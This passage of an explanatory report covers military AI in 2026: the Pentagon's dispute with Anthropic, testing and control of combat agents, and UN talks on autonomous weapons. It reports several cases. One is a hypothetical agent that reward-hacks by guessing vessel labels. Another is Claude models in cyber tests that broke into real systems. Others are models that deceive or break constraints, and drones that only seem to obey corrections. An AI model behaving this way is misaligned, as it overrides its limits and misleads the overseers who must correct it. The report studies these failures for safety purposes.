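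Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. OpenAI also opposed the use of its models in autonomous weapons but took a different approach. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that OpenAI agreed to allow use for any lawful purpose while negotiating the right to build technical guardrails into its systems. A working guardrail is stronger than a contract clause because it blocks the forbidden use, while a clause only makes that use a breach. But someone has to test whether the guardrail works, and an outsider can judge a published clause more easily than unpublished software.

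Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the department's directive on autonomous weapons remained in force, and the Pentagon could refuse a supplier's limits while keeping its own.

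### The courts and the removal of Claude

On 4 March Anthropic received a letter designating it a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to challenge the designation in court and to keep supplying Claude during the transition. He also wrote that operational decisions belong to the military, not to private companies.

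Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that the designation was unlawful retaliation against the company and that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks, according to Huamani (2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

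Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had apparently not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably agree. Without waiting for the court, the Pentagon was preparing by September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

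These cases are about the designation, so they won't settle whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon. But the majority's fear points to a real requirement that a supplier be unable to change a model after testers have approved it. The force can insist on a frozen copy under its own control, though Hegseth wanted to avoid using old models.

### Reward hacking and misalignment

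Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. One common form is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. A score can easily leave out something important, as it did for the X-62A's agents, which at first had no reason to avoid overloading the aircraft in simulation.

Suppose an unarmed version of the anchorage craft has to identify every vessel in its square by dawn. In training, the agent loses a point for each contact still marked "unknown" at the end. With three faint radar echoes left, it could spend 20 minutes inspecting them or mark all three "fishing boat". If nobody checks the labels, both options earn the same score and guessing is quicker, so training may well reinforce guessing. At sea, the agent could then give the officer a complete list in which three of the labels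 are guesses.

The developers wanted correct identifications but measured how often the "unknown" box was left empty, so an agent could behave this way without malice or a wish to escape control. They could fix the score by deducting more for a wrong label than for an "unknown" one, but someone would have to know what each vessel was to apply the deduction.

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who worked on AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence sites and attacked its own operator because the operator kept vetoing strikes. Many news outlets reported this as a real experiment. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken, that he was describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run it. The story illustrates how a badly chosen scoring rule could lead to dangerous behaviour, but it is not evidence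 that any drone has behaved this way.

### Evidence on staying within orders

Tests of language models outside combat provide better evidence. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

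In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version in November.

Research on agents suggests that the problem is more general. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Arike and colleagues (2025) in which agents gradually drifted from their assigned goals. It also cites a benchmark by M. Q. Li and colleagues (2026) in which many leading models broke constraints when testers pressured them to get results.

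It is unclear how far the cybersecurity incidents apply to combat. The testers had asked for break-ins and given the models false information, so the models exceeded their orders mainly by misjudging where they were. The anchorage craft would have different tools and a different task, and a separate program could lock its launcher outside the square. A failure rate also can't be calculated from a handful of incidents without the number of tests that went well.

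The misjudgment still matters because a combat agent would spend most of its training and testing in simulation before going to a real anchorage. If it treated a harbour pilot's launch as another simulated object, the mistake could be fatal. An enemy might encourage this mistake by broadcasting that an exercise was under way. The agent should follow the same order whether it believes a mission is real or simulated. Testers could check for the mistake cheaply by giving the agent conflicting signs about whether a mission is real and counting how often it holds fire.

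### What ordinary tests take for granted

Richard and colleagues ask how testers could establish any of this. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain or NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They concentrate on agents that help commanders plan and coordinate operations, not on agents that fire weapons. They identify eight assumptions behind ordinary tests, sort them into four groups, and argue that language-model agents weaken all eight.

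Testers assume that they can specify the system's behaviour well enough to try a few examples of each kind. Suppose a planning agent proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester might file both under "move a unit" and examine only the first. The agent also chooses which sources to consult, so testers can't fix all its inputs in advance, and it may gain new tools after certification.

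They also assume that the system is stable, but a language-model agent may produce different plans from the same starting point, and its memory changes as it works. Suppose the anchorage craft's agent infers one evening that a blue trawler is harmless, and records this without distinguishing it from what a camera has confirmed. The officer on duty the next evening then receives the guess as fact. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a retest. The agent's objective can also drift. If it changes its priorities, the officer may be unable to tell whether it has responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood her intent, because the result looks the same.

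The third assumption, composition, is that tests of the parts remain informative about the whole. Three agents planning supplies, strikes and reconnaissance might each produce a plan that is sound by itself, but the plans might assume different locations for the troops. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them.

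The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. A planning agent can generate recommendations faster than officers can examine them, especially in heavy fighting. A high approval rate is ambiguous, because approvals rise both when the agent improves and when officers stop checking. Richard and colleagues propose recording how often officers reject a recommendation and why. They offer no other remedies for these problems, since a proper assessment would need experiments with human operators.

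For the first three groups, their general advice is to replace the broad claim that an agent is safe with narrower claims that evidence can support:

- **A limited mission.** Developers of driverless cars define the roads, weather and speeds in which a car may drive itself, and test within those limits. Forces could do the same for an agent, though an enemy makes combat harder to define in advance than a motorway.
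- **The whole path.** Testers should judge each step the agent took as well as the result. This would catch the three guessed "fishing boats", which a check for an empty list would miss.
- **Rules that software enforces.** This is run-time assurance, applied to each tool that the agent tries to use.
- **Measured variation.** Testers run the same mission many times from the same memory, so that they can later distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.
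- **Checks in service.** Engineers keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, replay real inputs through it and compare its choices with those of the agent in use. A large difference triggers a new approval.

Judging whole paths takes a lot of work, so developers increasingly use a second language model as the judge. However, in tests by Khalifa and colleagues (2026), changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. An agent that wrote a convincing explanation for each guessed label might therefore pass. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to select cases for human review, but not for certification.

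Some uncertainty will remain even with these remedies. Richard and colleagues want every approval to have an expiry condition and a named person responsible for the remaining risk, which is sensible and adds little burden. But they infer the weaknesses of ordinary tests from how agents work and did not run any trials. Many of the remedies are new and untested in military command, and classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps.

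### The "Controllability Trap" framework

Sahoo tries to measure control during the mission, using a score that restricts the agent automatically when it falls. One component tests whether corrections work. If $\Delta B$ is a change in the agent's behaviour, the correction impact ratio is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\Delta B_{\text{actual}}}{\Delta B_{\text{intended}}}.$$

Suppose an officer tells a surveillance drone to stop watching a decoy. The drone acknowledges the order but redirects only 40% of its camera time. Sahoo calls this "correction absorption". It is more dangerous than an open refusal because the officer may think the drone has obeyed.

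The other components track whether the agent and operator agree on the meaning of orders and on the facts, how much of a budget for irreversible actions remains, how recent the last status report is, and what share of a swarm still responds coherently. Sahoo scales each to between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the lowest:

$$\text{CQS} = \min(n_1, n_2, \dots, n_6).$$

Below 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.2, they must take no autonomous actions and fall back on a predefined safe behaviour.

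Nobody appears to have tested these measures in a real or simulated system. Sahoo illustrates them with an invented mission in which an enemy feeds false data to eight surveillance drones, and acknowledges that the measures need to be calibrated through experiments.

| Minute | Event | Irreversible-action budget left | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mission starts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 23 | Enemy feeds in false data | 0.88 | 0.64 |
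| 28 | One drone absorbs a correction | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 33 | Commander resets that drone's picture of the situation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 45 | Full recovery | Not stated | 0.86 |

The last row fits the formula only if the commander has granted more budget. The drones can't recover budget they have already used, so without more, the overall score would stay at 0.71 or below. Sahoo's framework lets commanders replenish the budget, but the account of this mission doesn't include that step.

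Some components would be easier to use than others. Testers could measure the correction ratio at sea now, by ordering the anchorage craft to change course and comparing its response with the order. Measuring agreement on the meaning of an order requires a numerical distance between two meanings, and Sahoo lists the design of that measure as an open problem. Sahoo also points out that an enemy could deliberately lower the score so that functioning drones stop working, and a force that adopted the framework would need to test for that too.

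### Faster progress, narrower tasks and human error

Amodei was judging the systems of February 2026. He didn't present that judgment as permanent, and it shouldn't be treated as such, because AI has improved a great deal since then. Hegseth's strategy describes models as becoming "smarter and more robust every day". But more capable models aren't automatically more obedient, and in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, newer generations were not reliably safer. A better model also needs new tests, just as a retrained classifier does.

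Examples of narrow tasks make a stronger reply. Michael asked who could oppose a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base while soldiers sleep, and argued that intercepting a missile in space carries little risk. Few people would object to either, provided that friendly aircraft and satellites are safe. But neither task requires a language model to choose targets. The Patriot system intercepted missiles automatically decades ago using ordinary software. These examples are good arguments against a blanket ban on autonomy, but they don't show that a language model should be in control.

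Designers can also remove several of the weaknesses that Richard and colleagues identify by erasing the anchorage craft's memory after each 40-minute mission, fixing its set of tools and forbidding it to delegate. The language model could plan the patrol and answer the officer's questions, while a separate, tested program decided whether to fire. Variation between runs and misinterpreted orders would remain, but they would be more likely to cause a poor patrol than an unlawful attack. The craft would lose some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

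People also make mistakes. Michael said that a human may be unable to tell by eye what an incoming object is, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had training and authority when they shot down friendly aircraft. So the fair comparison is between the agent and a human crew doing the same job. If crews attack the wrong vessel on 2 missions in 1,000 and the agent does so on 1, using the agent should save lives.

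The averages do not show whether many agents make the same mistake at once. If 100 craft run the same model, a sentence planted in a shipping register could mislead all of them on the same night, whereas 100 crews would probably not all fall for the same trick. A fair trial would put crews and agents through the same raids, including attempts to fool many of them at once. Neither Amodei nor Michael cited such a comparison in making his case.

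## The United Nations talks: proposed legal limits on autonomous weapons

A contract that permits "any lawful use" of AI restricts autonomous weapons only as far as the law does, and governments disagree about whether that law needs to change. They have discussed the question for over a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

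### Which weapons the rules would cover

A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) did most of the preparation. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described its work at a preparatory meeting covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to write "elements of an instrument", a phrase that could mean a treaty or a non-binding declaration. They adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

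The report defines autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The anchorage craft would therefore probably meet the definition even on evenings when an officer approves every attack, as long as its software could attack without that approval. Its permitted targets are uncrewed, but its interceptors could still kill a crew.

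The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets, such as a formation that personnel have identified, and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. US policy makes much the same distinction. "Uncrewed attack boats" is a class, so the craft still meets the definition under this order.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. The new wording covers components "operating together", which could include a much looser network. A harbour radar that sometimes passes tracks to the craft might then count as part of an autonomous weapon and need its own legal review. The chair said the change made no real difference, but Sari doubts this.

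### The December 2025 draft

The *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's working draft of 18 December 2025, combined prohibitions with limits on the weapons that would remain legal. Negotiators changed it before September, so its details show what they were considering, not necessarily what they agreed.

The draft would prohibit using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise can't comply with the law of war. It would also prohibit attacking civilians with autonomous weapons and using any whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. These prohibitions mostly restate existing law.

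The proposed limits were more specific. States should restrict what types of target a weapon can attack, how long and where it can operate, and how many engagements it can carry out by itself. They should also make sure it can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to deactivate or destroy itself. The anchorage craft could meet the last condition even with its radio off, because a clock cuts power to its launcher.

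The draft gave no figures for any of these limits and said only that states "should" apply them. A limit on engagements should cover the whole operation as well as each machine. If the craft carries four interceptors, a software fault can cause at most four unintended engagements in an evening. If a navy sends out 20 craft with the same fault, the maximum is 80.

Some provisions were dropped in the final months. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons because, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations objected to its treaty-like wording. After the report was adopted, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed several topics still missing from the report, including legal reviews of modified weapons,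 limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission parameters, and the technical details of testing. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The Red Cross's case for a ban on unpredictable weapons

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It starts from the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, which include those whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. A commander also can't judge proportionality if she has no idea how much harm to expect.

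This doesn't require her to predict every movement. A gunner can't say exactly where a shell will land, but knows roughly how widely shells scatter and can aim so that a village is outside that area. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". The July draft also called for traceability and explainability. The chair acknowledged that some delegations didn't accept that such terms have an agreed legal meaning, and he added clarifications.

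One autonomous weapon can fail less often than another and still be less predictable. Suppose one craft attacks a fishing boat on 1 in 1,000 missions, whatever the conditions. A second does so on only 1 in 2,000, but only when some unknown condition is present. That condition occurs on 1 evening in 200, and the craft then fails 10% of the time. A critic of the ban could reasonably prefer the second craft because it harms half as many people. The ICRC's supporters could reply that the second craft's commander can't tell whether the risk on a given evening is zero or 1 in 10, so she can't take proper precautions. If testers discover that the condition is low sun on wet decks, she can keep the craft in harbour on those evenings and avoid nearly all the harm. The best argument for requiring an explanation is that the requirement makes developers look for the cause of failures.

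"Explain" could also be read as requiring too much. Engineers may be able to say when a neural network fails but not why it labelled a particular boat the way it did. A ban on systems whose individual decisions can't be explained might rule out most learned classifiers, including some that make fewer mistakes than people.

The ICRC wants two further rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire them. On 3 December, the ICRC renewed its call for this ban in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog.

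The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It would exclude objects that may be lawful targets only while in military use, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Harpy's radar targets would pass this test, while the first rule would ban Ukraine's quadcopters that can attack soldiers without approval. Neither rule would protect the crew of an enemy patrol boat, since the boat is military by nature and the weapon's target profile is the boat. The second rule would also be hard to apply at the anchorage if the enemy packed explosives into an ordinary fishing boat and steered it by radio, because lawyers could argue over whether the conversion had made the boat military by nature or only by use.

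### Meaningful human control

Campaigners for a treaty often say that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but it generally means that a person must understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee the effects of an attack, and be able to limit or stop them. A person who approves a target without the time or information to refuse has only nominal control, as some Patriot crews had in 2003.

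Control also matters for blame, as in Devitt's account of responsibility. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the expert group, the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the draft's recognition that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a deliberately flexible phrase from its own directive. The December draft combined the two terms, judgment and control, in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Negotiators could all accept this wording partly because it doesn't settle whether human control can end once the weapon is launched.

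Suppose the anchorage craft loses its link at minute 31 and attacks at minute 35. Someone who thinks control in advance is enough would say the commander controlled the attack by choosing the square, the class of target and the 40 minutes. On a stricter view, nobody controlled it, because nobody could have stopped it. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text doesn't require constant direct control and sets no new legal standard. A treaty could settle this disagreement by stating when control in advance is enough, for instance only against uncrewed objects and for a short time.

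### The objection that existing law is enough

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said the law of war already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It argued that the weapons could reduce civilian harm and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. India supported further discussion but warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research.

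This objection is strong against rules that only repeat existing law, because a state that ignores the current ban on indiscriminate attacks is unlikely to obey a second one. National testers also know their own weapons far better than diplomats do, and a fixed time limit, such as one hour, could rule out a harmless patrol of empty sea.

The objection is weaker against rules that existing law doesn't contain, such as the ban on targeting people. Austria argued that without common rules, each state will develop its own interpretation. Suppose one navy accepts an unintended engagement on 1 in 10,000 missions and another accepts 1 in 100. Both can claim that their weapons comply with the law, and neither has to publish its tests. Both could still make that claim under a treaty that required weapons to be "adequately" reliable, so supporters need more precise wording or at least a common way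 of testing.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists workshops at which a UN research institute took delegates through realistic scenarios with legal questions. The scenario collection includes some set at sea. If ten governments assessed one of these scenarios and published their answers, everyone could see how far their legal interpretations differ, and no government would have to reveal a weapon's software.

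### Legal reviews of weapons that change

Much of the case for relying on existing law rests on legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, though US policy also requires legal reviews. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish the results, and no international body checks them.

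An agent may receive new software every month after its review, whereas a rifle stays much the same. The December draft called for a new review when a modification has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The experts hadn't settled the question by September, and the United States and France both said it needed more time.

To review an updated anchorage craft, lawyers would first need to know exactly which version their colleagues approved, for what waters and under what kind of order. They would need a list of what has changed since then, including training data, sensors, tactics and the information the craft receives from elsewhere. They would also need to know whether it can keep learning after approval, and whether its supplier can alter it remotely. Then they would need test results for both versions on the same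 cases, broken down by type of vessel. In this invented example, engineers show each version 100,000 civilian vessels and count how many it mistakes for attack boats:

| Vessels | Old version's mistakes | New version's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 fishing boats | 90 | 10 |
| 10,000 harbour launches | 10 | 60 |
| All 100,000 | 100 | 70 |

The new version makes 30% fewer mistakes overall but is six times as likely to misidentify a launch. A lawyer who saw only the bottom row might approve it. Launches carry pilots out to the supply ships, so they may well be the vessels closest to the fighting.

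Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the rate of mistakes by 15%, the final rate is

$$1.15^{10} \approx 4$$

times the original. No single update might look significant, so reviewers should compare each version with the last one they fully reviewed, not with the previous month's.

If a full review takes six weeks and updates arrive every four, the lawyers will never catch up. They could instead approve a set of tests and pass marks in advance. An update that passed the tests for every type of vessel could go into service, and the lawyers would review it only if it failed or if the craft's task, waters or targets changed. This would save time, but it relies on the tests covering whatever the update has made worse.

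### Testing the draft's terms at the anchorage

Engineers can measure a property of the craft for each of the draft's terms, and a person then has to decide whether the result is acceptable in that harbour that evening.

| Term | What an engineer could test | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whether the craft and its interceptors stay inside the 10 km square | Whether the square is in a suitable place tonight |
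| Duration | Whether the launcher locks after 40 minutes | How long this evening's picture of the shipping stays valid |
| Type of target | How often it mistakes each kind of vessel for an attack boat | Whether attacking this class is lawful and worth the risk |
| Number of engagements | Whether it stops after the permitted number | How many mistakes the whole fleet could make before anyone notices |
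| Timely deactivation | The longest delay between a stop command and a safe state | How much harm is acceptable in that time |
| "Adequately predictable and reliable" | The failure rate, with a confidence bound | What rate is adequate with these vessels nearby |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | What the officer could see and how long she had | Whether that was enough for a real decision |

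The limits in the first two rows require the least judgment once the mission has started, and the limit in the last row requires the most. But engineers can measure something relevant even to "context-appropriate" control. If they find that the officer has four seconds per target and no camera image, a reviewer will struggle to call her control appropriate in a crowded harbour.

Under the draft, those responsible for the weapon should also be able to anticipate its effects "adequately". Testing this means testing the commander as well as the craft. Before each of 100 simulated evenings, she could write down a range that she is 90% sure will contain the shortest distance between any explosion and a crewed vessel. Her confidence is justified if about 90 of the ranges are right, but if only 60 are, she can't anticipate the effects as well as she thinks. She could get every range right by always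 writing "between 0 and 10 km", so the ranges must also be narrow enough to help her decide whether to launch.

### The decision of 21 November

Supporters of a treaty wanted to move quickly. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the CCW committee, suggested finishing the draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Midway through the November conference, 98 countries supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

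These numbers mattered less because the talks required consensus, and the United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, attributes the talks' failure to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

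The experts now have two years to develop an instrument "by consensus". They could still produce a treaty, but any of the 128 parties can block it. Before the conference, Panama doubted whether the group was worth keeping without a mandate to negotiate, while South Africa warned against moving the subject to another forum. Governments faced a similar choice over landmines in the 1990s, when supporters of a complete ban negotiated their own treaty outside the CCW. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not.
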